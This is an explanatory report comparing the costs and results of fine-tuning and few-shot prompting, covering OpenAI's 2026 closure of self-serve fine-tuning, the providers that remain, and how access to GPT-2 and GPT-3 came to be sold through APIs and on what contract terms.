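Renting chips directly may be cheaper than using Tinker. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as the computing alone, though Huynh wrote it for a cloud company, which has an interest in the comparison. On a bill of $1.32, the difference is about a dollar at most.

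Hosting is a bigger consideration. Together AI, another company that fine-tunes open-weight models, runs the fine-tuned model on chips dedicated to the customer. Its *Fine-Tuning Pricing* states that it bills for these chips by the minute, "even when the model is not actively being used". In June 2026, a dedicated H100 chip for running a model cost $6.49 an hour, according to *Together AI GPU rental pricing* (2026), on the price-comparison site gpu-cost.pages.dev.

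When a chip is rented by the hour, breaking even depends on how many queries it handles per hour. An hour of the chip costs as much as 1,250 queries to GPT-4.1 with examples in the prompt, or 2,950 if the examples are cached. A shop that gets 50 emails an hour would spend most of its money on idle time. But a researcher with 100,000 texts to process could rent the chip for a day. At 300 tokens per text and 400 tokens a second, a tenth of the ideal speed calculated earlier for a 50-billion-parameter model, the job would take 21 hours and cost $135. The same job would cost $220 on GPT-4.1 with cached examples.

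### Replacing a large model with a small one

So far the shop has used the same model for both methods. Fine-tuning saves far more if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one. If a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini could write replies as well as GPT-4.1 with examples, the shop would save 0.172 cents a query even with caching, and would recover its $15 training bill after about 8,700 queries.

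Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022. They fine-tuned T0, an open-weight model with 11 billion parameters, using a method related to LoRA that trains even fewer parameters, and they prompted GPT-3 with a typical 41 examples. Training T0 took 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, while GPT-3 needed 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for a single query, so fine-tuning used less computation in total after about 20 queries. Training took half an hour on one chip and cost about $2.

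The fine-tuned model, T0, needed about 1,300 times less computation per query than GPT-3 because it has a sixteenth of the parameters, its design halves the arithmetic for each token, and its input is 40 times shorter without the examples. Caching GPT-3's examples would remove only the last of these advantages and move the break-even point to about 780 queries. T0 also scored higher on the tests, though it had already been trained on many similar tasks.

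### What the price lists leave out

The shop in the example already had 3,300 replies. If someone paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each one before training, that adds about $555 to the $75 bill. The break-even point for GPT-4.1 then rises from 22,000 queries to 185,000, or about 1.6 million with caching. A shop that had to write the replies from scratch would pay much more, whereas prompting needs only a handful of good examples. Both methods need a separate set of emails for testing, so that cost doesn't affect the comparison.

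The first training run may also fail to produce a good model, so developers often try several settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step, and pay for each attempt. Five attempts would cost $375 at GPT-4.1's prices. Together AI also charges for any test examples the customer runs during training, and most jobs cost at least $4, according to its *Pricing*. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a way to grade the model's answers, cost even more. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 an hour for the o4-mini model, plus the cost of any OpenAI model that did the grading.

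Researchers with sensitive data may not be able to use a hosted service. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, notes that Stanford has not approved Together AI or Tinker for its data. Researchers can instead train on the university's own computers, where they keep control of the data but have to schedule the chips and install the software. If that work takes a few days, the researcher's time costs more than any training bill in the table.

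The customer may also have to fine-tune again, because a fine-tuned model depends on a base model that its owner can withdraw. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and offered replacements that customers could fine-tune. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the fine-tuned versions of those replacements, and for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a model only 18 months old at that date. If the shop's model lasted 18 months, the shop would need over 1,200 queries a month to recover the $75, or 10,400 with caching. Prompts also need retesting on a new model, but the shop can send it the same examples the same day.

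Open-weight models offer some protection, because an owner can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. But hosted services still drop them. Tinker retired 19 models in June 2026, including several versions of Llama and Qwen. A customer who had saved the LoRA parameters could use them elsewhere, but only with the same base model.

Even without a shutdown, a fine-tuned model can become poor value as newer models get cheaper. At OpenAI's reduced rate for slower processing, GPT-6 Luna, one of its cheapest models, would draft a reply with 2,000 tokens of cached examples in its prompt for less than 0.005 cents. If it first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the reply would cost 0.03 cents. The shop's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs 0.09 cents a reply even at its own half-price rate, so the shop might save money by going back to prompting, even though it has already paid for the training.

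## Does fine-tuning still give better results than prompting, and who still offers it?

Comparing the prices of fine-tuning and few-shot prompting makes sense only if the two methods work about equally well. In 2020 the best fine-tuned models scored far higher than GPT-3 on standard tests. The gap has probably narrowed since, but nobody outside the leading companies can measure it properly on the newest models. OpenAI, for example, never let ordinary customers fine-tune its GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, and it is now shutting down its fine-tuning service.

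### GPT-3 against smaller models

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. For comparison they used a version of BERT fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned results that anyone had published. These are the average scores and four of the individual ones:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned result |
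|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE average | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| COPA (picking the likelier cause or effect) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| CB (whether a text supports a claim) | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| Word in Context | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT's average score, far fewer than BERT had. But GPT-3 was over 500 times larger than BERT, and it still scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned results. The leading model on COPA had 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

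GPT-3 did worst on tasks that required comparing two sentences. It did best on tasks like COPA, perhaps because choosing a likely continuation is similar to its pretraining task.

Two years later, Liu and colleagues compared few-shot GPT-3 with T0, the 11-billion-parameter model that cost them about $2 to fine-tune. They gave both models the same number of examples, between 20 and 70 depending on the dataset. T0's median accuracy over nine datasets was 72.4 per cent and GPT-3's was 66.6.

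However, T0 scored 66.9 per cent before this fine-tuning, with no examples in its prompt. Its developers had trained it on a large mixture of other tasks, which was enough to match GPT-3, and the new examples added only 5.5 points. So the result is good evidence that a small model with the right training can replace a large one, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples beats prompting with them.

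T0 also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each. The organisers keep the test answers secret, so nobody can tune a model to them. Fine-tuned T0 scored 75.8 per cent, compared with 73.5 for people and 62.7 for GPT-3. Liu's team tested only tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, so it's less clear that the results would hold for writing emails or summaries.

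### The same model on both sides

Some researchers also thought that prompted models coped better with unusual inputs, where fine-tuned models often fail because they have learned shortcuts. But most of the studies behind this view compared prompting a huge model like GPT-3 with fine-tuning a much smaller one.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same models, seven sizes of Meta's OPT from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. It gave each method 16 examples and repeated the experiment with ten random sets.

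Their main task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right just by checking whether the sentences share words, so the team also tested the models on HANS, a dataset in which that shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the doctor", although the words are the same. The examples came from two other datasets, RTE and MNLI. This table gives the lead of fine-tuning over prompting on HANS, in percentage points:

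| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 125 million | −11 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

The top row repeats the unfair comparison between larger prompted models and smaller fine-tuned ones, and prompting wins easily. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning did much better than prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and about as well at 30 billion. Much of prompting's supposed advantage therefore came from using bigger models.

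The bottom row might mean that prompting catches up with fine-tuning as models grow, but it covers only one model, and both methods gave inconsistent results. Prompted with MNLI examples, the largest model did well on HANS in only four of the ten runs.

### Prompts with thousands of examples

OPT's context window of 2,048 tokens couldn't hold a prompt with even 32 examples from RTE, whereas fine-tuning can use any number. Later models have windows large enough for hundreds or thousands of examples, which removes much of this disadvantage of prompting.

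Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that prompts containing many examples improved results on a wide range of tasks and could match fine-tuning. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that accuracy on tasks with many possible labels kept rising as they added examples to the prompt, up to thousands. Fine-tuning needed more data to work well, but could become more accurate than prompting once it had enough.

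Long prompts are expensive, though. If the online shop put 1,000 old emails with their replies into GPT-4.1's prompt, at 300 tokens a pair, the cached examples alone would cost 15 cents for each new email. The fine-tuned model costs 0.18 cents per email, so the shop would recover the $75 training cost after about 500 emails.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran the most careful recent comparison. They worried that models might have seen standard test questions in pretraining, so they invented six artificial languages whose grammars produce meaningless strings of symbols. They gave 18 open-weight models between 1 and 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as training text, and used the best settings for each method.

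They checked whether the model gave correct new strings a higher probability than strings with errors. They couldn't compare the loss directly, because a prompted model and a fine-tuned one start from different inputs and parameters.

Fine-tuning was better at recognising new strings from the same language as the examples, although prompting came close in a few models. When the test strings came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if that language was similar to the first. Larger models learned better from prompts, while models of all sizes learned about equally well from fine-tuning. The results of prompting also depended on which tokens the researchers used as symbols, which should make no difference if a model has learned the grammar.

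Ghosh and colleagues think unequal conditions explain many of the earlier disagreements. Some studies that found fine-tuning better, including Liu's, used models of different sizes or had highly variable results. Some that found prompting better had barely trained the fine-tuned model, in one case with a single pass through the examples, compared with the 50 passes Ghosh's team used.

The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and they were tested on meaningless strings, so they couldn't use what they had already learned. Prompting worked better in the larger models, so it would probably work better in a frontier model than it did in these tests.

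### Learning facts

Fine-tuning seems to be worse than prompting at teaching a model facts it can reason with. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Boris taught Anna" might not be able to answer "Who was Anna's teacher?", but it can answer easily if the sentence is in the prompt.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compared the two methods by giving models the same invented facts, which they could not have seen in pretraining, either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Prompted models were generally better at reversing a relation or combining two facts to reach a conclusion. Fine-tuned models improved when the training text also included such conclusions, which a model had worked out from the facts in its prompt.

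This is consistent with the results on artificial languages, because the tasks are different. Repeated training is good at teaching a model a pattern, such as a consistent way of sorting or writing. Particular facts that a customer wants the model to use, such as those in last month's price list, usually belong in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also mention a puzzling result from experiments by Min and colleagues, in which prompting still worked when the examples had the wrong labels. The examples may sometimes do little more than show the model which of its existing abilities to use. If so, prompting should work best on tasks the model can nearly do already, and better pretraining will increase the number of such tasks.

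### Reinforcement learning against better prompts

Fine-tuning increasingly means reinforcement learning, which may teach more than ordinary fine-tuning does on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared two ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on counting problems. The first was GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens whatever led to better-than-average attempts. The second was ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on new problems, even though Chaudhry made 27 trial runs to find good settings for the second method and none for GRPO. The result is clear, but it covers only one narrow task and a small model, and Chaudhry didn't test prompting.

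Prompting has also improved. *GEPA* (2025) describes a system that automatically improves a prompt by reviewing the model's attempts at a task in words and rewriting the instructions accordingly. On four sets of tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method used for fine-tuning, by up to 19 per cent. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation scores after between 243 and 1,179 attempts, while GRPO used 24,000.

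Other comparisons are less favourable to prompting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Chang and Chen (2026), who got competitive results with a simpler way of searching for prompts but found that GRPO was better on some tasks. It suggests that which method does better depends on whether a short instruction is enough to solve the task and whether the search finds it. The type of feedback also matters, because GRPO learns from a score, while GEPA can use a more informative written explanation of what went wrong.

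These results suggest that neither method is generally better. They also leave out the models most customers would want to use in late 2026. Someone choosing between a prompted frontier model and a fine-tuned smaller one has to test both on their own task.

### When is fine-tuning worth the trouble?

*You probably don't want to fine-tune* (2026), a blog post from September, makes the practical case for prompting. The training itself is cheap, but specialists may need several weeks to produce the first good model, because they have to choose a base model, collect examples, try different settings and read a lot of output.

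Good training examples are often the hardest part of fine-tuning to get. Privacy rules may prevent a company from training on its real records, and examples written by another model tend to be too similar. According to the post, many models, when asked for a story, write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne. A model trained on a thousand model-written examples may learn to imitate the model that wrote them and still fail on real cases.

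Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the customer didn't think to test. A model that sorts insurance claims has to notice when two accounts of an accident contradict each other, even if no training example covers this. Engineers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. LoRA reduces the risk because it changes the model less, but the model may also learn less as a result. Given this risk, when a small fine-tuned model scores above the frontier models on its maker's own test, the post takes the result as a sign that the test is too narrow.

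A fine-tuned model also doesn't improve when a newer model is released. According to the post, at the end of 2025 no model with fewer than 35 billion parameters could complete one simple coding task in any of ten attempts. By April 2026, two models of about that size or smaller succeeded nine times out of ten, and by September a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded eight times. A team that spent early 2026 fine-tuning a small model for this task might have done better to wait for a newer one.

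Fine-tuning makes more sense at very high volumes. The post calculates that renting one H100 for a year costs $44,000, which would also buy about 96 billion tokens from Claude Sonnet 5 if most of them were cached input. To match that price, the fine-tuned model would have to process 182,000 tokens a minute, day and night. The chip could easily do this, but few companies have that much work of a single kind. (Tinker, which charges by the token, avoids this problem.)

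The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to explain to job seekers why a vacancy suited them. This shortened its prompts by 80 per cent and helped it go from sending under a million messages a month to about 20 million, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024).

The same announcement gives the example of Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers. Harvey had tried prompting, looking up relevant documents, and fine-tuning, and found that none of them gave the model enough knowledge of case law. OpenAI then trained a special model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. These success stories come from the company selling the service, and GPT-4 is now a weak model to compare against, but Harvey's experience suggests that ordinary fine-tuning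 may not be enough to teach a model a whole new field.

A customer with a handful of examples should normally start with a prompt, because it takes an afternoon and may be good enough. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the customer has hundreds or thousands of real examples, needs a format or style that rarely changes, and sends many queries. New facts usually belong in the prompt. If the model also has to handle unexpected requests, the risk that fine-tuning will make it forget other abilities is a further reason not to fine-tune.

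Customers can combine fine-tuning with prompting by training a model on prompts that contain examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open-weight models on translation and on turning questions into database queries. Models trained with random examples later gained little from relevant ones. Models trained with examples that closely resembled the question tended to copy the examples' answers, and did worse on questions with no close match. Training with a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

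### OpenAI closes its service

In April 2024, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models since the previous August. It predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. Two years later, it began to shut the service down. These are the main dates from OpenAI's list of retirements:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
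| 7 May 2026 | No fine-tuning for organisations that have never used it |
| 2 July 2026 | No new training for organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | No new training for anyone |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI told developers by email why it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. It said fewer customers needed fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

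The claim about cost is plausible because cached examples add little to the price of a query. The claim about quality is harder to check, since outsiders can't fine-tune GPT-5.5 and compare it with a prompted version. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer points out that customers could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 models in the ordinary way, and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. Demand may have fallen partly because OpenAI offered nothing newer to fine-tune.

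The same developer asks whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted. Others in the thread complain that prices for new models have gone up and that there is nothing left to experiment with. One guesses that OpenAI is short of chips and might bring fine-tuning back when it has more. A fine-tuned model with few users does tie up memory that could serve other customers. In another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer wonders whether OpenAI's aim is to save money, and regrets losing what they saw as the main attraction of its services.

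*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues more generally that the large companies are training their models for a few uses, especially in their own coding tools, which makes the models less adaptable elsewhere. If so, customers with unusual needs may have more reason to fine-tune than before.

OpenAI had assured customers that their fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models. One developer in the forum expected six months' warning, which is OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires shorter notice. But OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day can use it for eight days, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity.

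OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that customers can't repeat their fine-tuning on any remaining OpenAI model. It adds that Luna costs less per token but by default reasons before answering, so its replies can be slower and may cost more overall.

### The remaining providers

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, is keeping some of them for longer. In early 2026, it planned to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until 31 March 2027, but only for customers who had started fine-tuning them there by the end of March 2026. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, it said it would offer training until it retired the base model, and would run fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after that.

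In May 2026, Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for managing what goes into a model's prompt and so gains if customers give up fine-tuning.

In the article, Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, thinks customers have split into two groups. A few specialised companies, such as the makers of the coding tool Cursor, are training models more than ever, with their own experts and chips. Most others now improve the prompts and software around a model instead. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives.

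For everyone else, open-weight models are the most dependable option for fine-tuning. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Customers write the program that controls the training and own the result, while Together AI runs the computers. Thinking Machines' Tinker also lets customers fine-tune Qwen and Kimi models, using LoRA.

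The online shop can't move its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to any of these companies, because OpenAI keeps the parameters. But it can reuse its old emails to train another model.

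## How did access to the largest models come to be sold through APIs, and on what terms?

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it declined to publish the parameters of the full-size model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, called this unusual because AI researchers normally shared their trained models freely. Howard described the academic reaction as mostly negative. Critics said the model was nothing special and OpenAI only wanted publicity.

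Less than two years later, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and had licensed it to Microsoft. As of 2026, the leading American companies sell their best models only as a service, and they offer some of them only to certain customers.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because it worried that people would use it to automate false news stories, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released a version with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size, but not the training text or training code. OpenAI admitted that some other researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the risks.

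It then published larger versions in steps:

| Date | Largest version that anyone could download |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million parameters |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI gave partners in AI and security research early access to the larger versions. To decide when to release the next version, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would publish a similar model, and whether anyone was misusing the versions already released. In August, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, or a discovery by one of its partners, could still change its plan to publish the last version.

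When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University, one of its partners, had asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, although no one had found them doing so.

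This is weak evidence that the caution was unnecessary. People who misuse a downloaded model on their own computers have no reason to tell its developer, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Other groups had released larger models by then, so holding GPT-2 back longer would have achieved little.

### GPT-3 as a service

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that it would start as a free two-month private trial. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them:

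- Sales would help to pay for its research, including research on safety.
- The models were so large that few organisations could run them, whereas a small business could send requests to an API.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off access, which it can't do with a model that people have downloaded.

For the last reason, OpenAI vetted both its customers and what they built. Developers admitted to the trial could experiment, but they needed a second approval, called a production review, before opening an application to the public. The reviewers asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

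The online shop's email tool would probably have passed review easily, since it writes short replies about orders and staff could read each one before sending it. A website where anyone could generate unlimited text from any prompt would have been much harder to approve. OpenAI suggested making such applications safer by limiting the length of the text, filtering it or having a person review it.

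Academics could apply through a separate programme. It received tens of thousands of applications, but OpenAI began with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI therefore influenced who could study its model and which questions they could study.

### What did Microsoft's exclusive licence give it?

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI said the same day that the deal wouldn't affect others' access to the model through its API. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the licence gave the company "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", including a set of technical advances (*Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*).

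| | An API customer | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| What it received | Text that the model produced | GPT-3's code and the technical advances in it |
| How it could use the model | By sending requests to OpenAI's service | By building the model directly into its own products |
| Who could have this kind of access | Anyone OpenAI approved | Only Microsoft |

The exclusivity therefore applied to the technology behind the model. An API customer could build a product around GPT-3's answers but couldn't inspect the model, alter it freely or move it to other computers. Unlike Microsoft, which was much better protected, the customer had to accept the change or find another supplier if OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew the model.

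The exact limits of the deal are unclear. Microsoft didn't disclose the price and didn't immediately reply when Gizmodo asked which areas of exclusivity it was claiming.

Microsoft and OpenAI were already closely tied. GeekWire noted that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and GPT-3 had been trained on Microsoft's computers and now ran on them. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, goes further and calls OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite" from 2019 onwards. It argues that the investment bought Microsoft privileged access to OpenAI's models and a chance to steer its work.

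Microsoft said the arrangement would help to democratise AI, meaning that researchers, hobbyists and businesses could use GPT-3. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* argued that an exclusive licence, on top of OpenAI's decision not to publish the code, was a troubling development for that goal. The disagreement is partly about what "democratise" means. An API lets many more people use a large model, but it doesn't let them study how it works or build their own version.

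### The end of the waiting list

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) said better safeguards had made this possible, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free filter for harmful text.

OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live, and it published a list of things that customers could not use GPT-3 to write. Some were obvious, such as malware and spam, but others were legal. OpenAI banned text meant for political campaigns, and it banned adult content because its systems couldn't reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

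A political scientist who wanted to test whether campaign leaflets written by GPT-3 changed people's minds could now open an account without waiting, but would have been wise to ask OpenAI before starting. OpenAI said it worked with researchers on the harms such persuasion could cause, but it still decided whether a study could go ahead.

### The case for controlled access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Solaiman's work, which places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted services, APIs and downloadable parameters in between. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness. GPT-2 went from partly closed to downloadable in nine months, while GPT-3 went no further than the API.

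In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) gave the best-known argument for offering access to a model without releasing copies of it. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and controls how people interact with it, so that they can use its safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. The developer has to restrict what people do with the model and also stop them from removing the restrictions. Stopping them is very difficult once they have a copy, because a user can cheaply fine-tune an open-weight model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Shevlane therefore thought that structured access works best when the model stays on the developer's computers.

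OpenAI (2024) later gave an example in a comment to a US government agency, saying that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If OpenAI had published those models, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without contacting the company.

This shows that the owner of an API can catch some misuse, but it doesn't show how much harm OpenAI prevented, because the hackers may have moved to another model. In its comment, OpenAI predicts that the abilities of today's best models will eventually spread widely. Like the staged release of GPT-2, controlled access probably gives people time to prepare. How much time depends on how far the closed models are ahead of the ones anyone can download.

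The argument from cost was strongest in 2020. Even on modern hardware, a private copy of GPT-3 needs at least five H100 chips. Buying them, with their share of the servers and network, would cost about $200,000 at the prices used earlier:

- 5 × $40,000 = $200,000
- $200,000 / $60 per million tokens ≈ 3.3 billion tokens

At OpenAI's original price, a customer could start with a 1,000-token request for 6 cents, and would have to process more than three billion tokens before spending as much on the API. Today someone could rent the same five chips for about $10 an hour, so the API has a smaller advantage for a model of GPT-3's size. It still saves the customer from setting up and maintaining the model.

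OpenAI was also right that sales could fund research. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 more than covered its compute bill, though not all its other costs. But the more the leading companies earn from access, the more computers they can buy, which makes it harder for anyone else to catch up, as critics of the API model had feared from the start.

### Dependence and concentration

Luitse and Denkena (2021), in *The great Transformer*, argued that large language models had become infrastructure for AI research and development. They said these models fit the business model of the big technology companies and gave those companies more power. Their example was GPT-3, which they said companies were turning into a commodity by charging for an API and licensing the model exclusively. They thought this raised questions about monopoly and dependency in a field already divided by who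 could afford large-scale computing.

Luitse and Denkena were also concerned about corporate influence over research. Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020, and they attribute the firing to critical research on large language models. A company that both employs the researchers and owns the models can discourage work that embarrasses it.

The worry about monopoly looks less serious now than in 2021, at least for the models themselves. Meta and others soon published models about as large as GPT-3, and in 2026 the best model is sometimes OpenAI's, sometimes Anthropic's and sometimes Google's. The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly, which would be surprising if a single company controlled the market.

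Ownership of the computers that run these models is also concentrated. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had to form partnerships with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to train and run their models. So a customer who depends on OpenAI may indirectly depend on Microsoft too.

Competition hasn't ended customers' dependence on providers either. A customer who uses only prompts can switch from GPT to Claude in an afternoon, but one who has fine-tuned a model can't take it to another company. OpenAI's customers face this problem now, as the company closes its fine-tuning service. A researcher who has spent a year studying one model can't switch at all, because the research is about that particular model.

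Shevlane responded to the concern about research by proposing further development of structured access, including both the interfaces and the institutions around them. In principle, a laboratory could let outside researchers examine a model's internals without giving them a copy. When apc shared an article by Shevlane on the Alignment Forum, a commenter doubted that companies would do this, because good research tools are hard to build and making them fit for outsiders takes even more work. The commenter asked whether anyone could buy a subscription to Anthropic's interpretability tools, which its staff use to study what happens inside a model.

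*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports special access programmes for academics but warns that they could entrench inequalities, for instance if places went mainly to well-connected institutions. It recommends a standard procedure for granting access, which a public body such as the National AI Research Resource could set in the United States. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, rather than companies, assign access according to whether people want a model for learning, exploration or frontier work, and limit what the model can do.

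These proposals respond to the critics' strongest point, that a private company writes the rules and can change them. They would change who is in charge of the model, but people would be just as dependent on a model they can't download.

### What customers agree to

Most of the rules are in contracts that few customers read closely. Perhaps the most important rule for researchers governs how they may use a model's output. Business customers own the output under OpenAI's contract, according to an August 2026 copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But OpenAI's current agreement also forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products, with certain exceptions.

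An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, listed two exceptions. Customers could use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. They could also use it to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they didn't distribute or sell those models.

Under those terms, the online shop could have asked GPT-4.1 to label 10,000 reviews as complaints about the product or about delivery, then trained a small open-weight model on the labels for its own use. If an academic had done the same and published the model with a paper, the exception would no longer have protected them. They would have had to argue that a model for sorting reviews doesn't compete with OpenAI, which sells a service for almost any task involving text. That argument would probably have been right, but a cautious university lawyer might not have wanted to rely on it.

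Anthropic's rule is broader. Under its Commercial Terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic expressly approves. Read literally, this could cover a company that builds a coding assistant on Claude, since Anthropic sells one too. Google also bans the use of Gemini to develop competing models.

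These clauses give the leading companies an advantage because they forbid one of the cheapest ways for a rival to catch up, which is to distill a large model's answers into a small model. The companies can reply that without them, a competitor could copy much of the value of an expensive model by paying only for the tokens.

Business customers get fairly strong privacy promises by default, while individual subscribers get weaker ones. Anthropic's Commercial Terms bar it from training models on business customers' content, according to ConductAtlas. Terms.Law, a legal site that compares the contracts, interprets Anthropic's consumer terms as allowing it to train on chats unless the user turns this off. A researcher who pastes interview transcripts into an ordinary chatbot account may therefore have less protection than one who sends the same text through the API.

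Some customers with sensitive data also negotiate "zero data retention", under which the company doesn't store their requests. But Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it designate certain models as "Covered Models", for which it may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, despite any zero-retention agreement. A hospital that can send patient records only if nobody keeps them would have to avoid those models, however much it was willing to pay.

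The argument for structured access also supports keeping records, because a company can't look for misuse in conversations it has deleted. The more dangerous a model's abilities are, the stronger the case for keeping records, so privacy may be hardest to get on the most capable models.

Other terms decide who can become a customer at all:

- Location. OpenAI's API is open only to developers in supported countries, and its contract bans use in places under a US embargo. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own regional ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China.
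- Identity. In April 2025, OpenAI began to require organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models.
- Speed. Companies limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. In 2025, OpenAI reserved its highest standard limits for customers who had spent at least $1,000 and had first paid at least 30 days earlier.

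A rate limit can matter as much as a price. Suppose the shop wants to answer 50,000 old emails, using 2,300 tokens for each:

- 50,000 × 2,300 = 115 million tokens
- at 30,000 tokens a minute: 3,833 minutes, or about 64 hours
- at 1 million tokens a minute: 115 minutes

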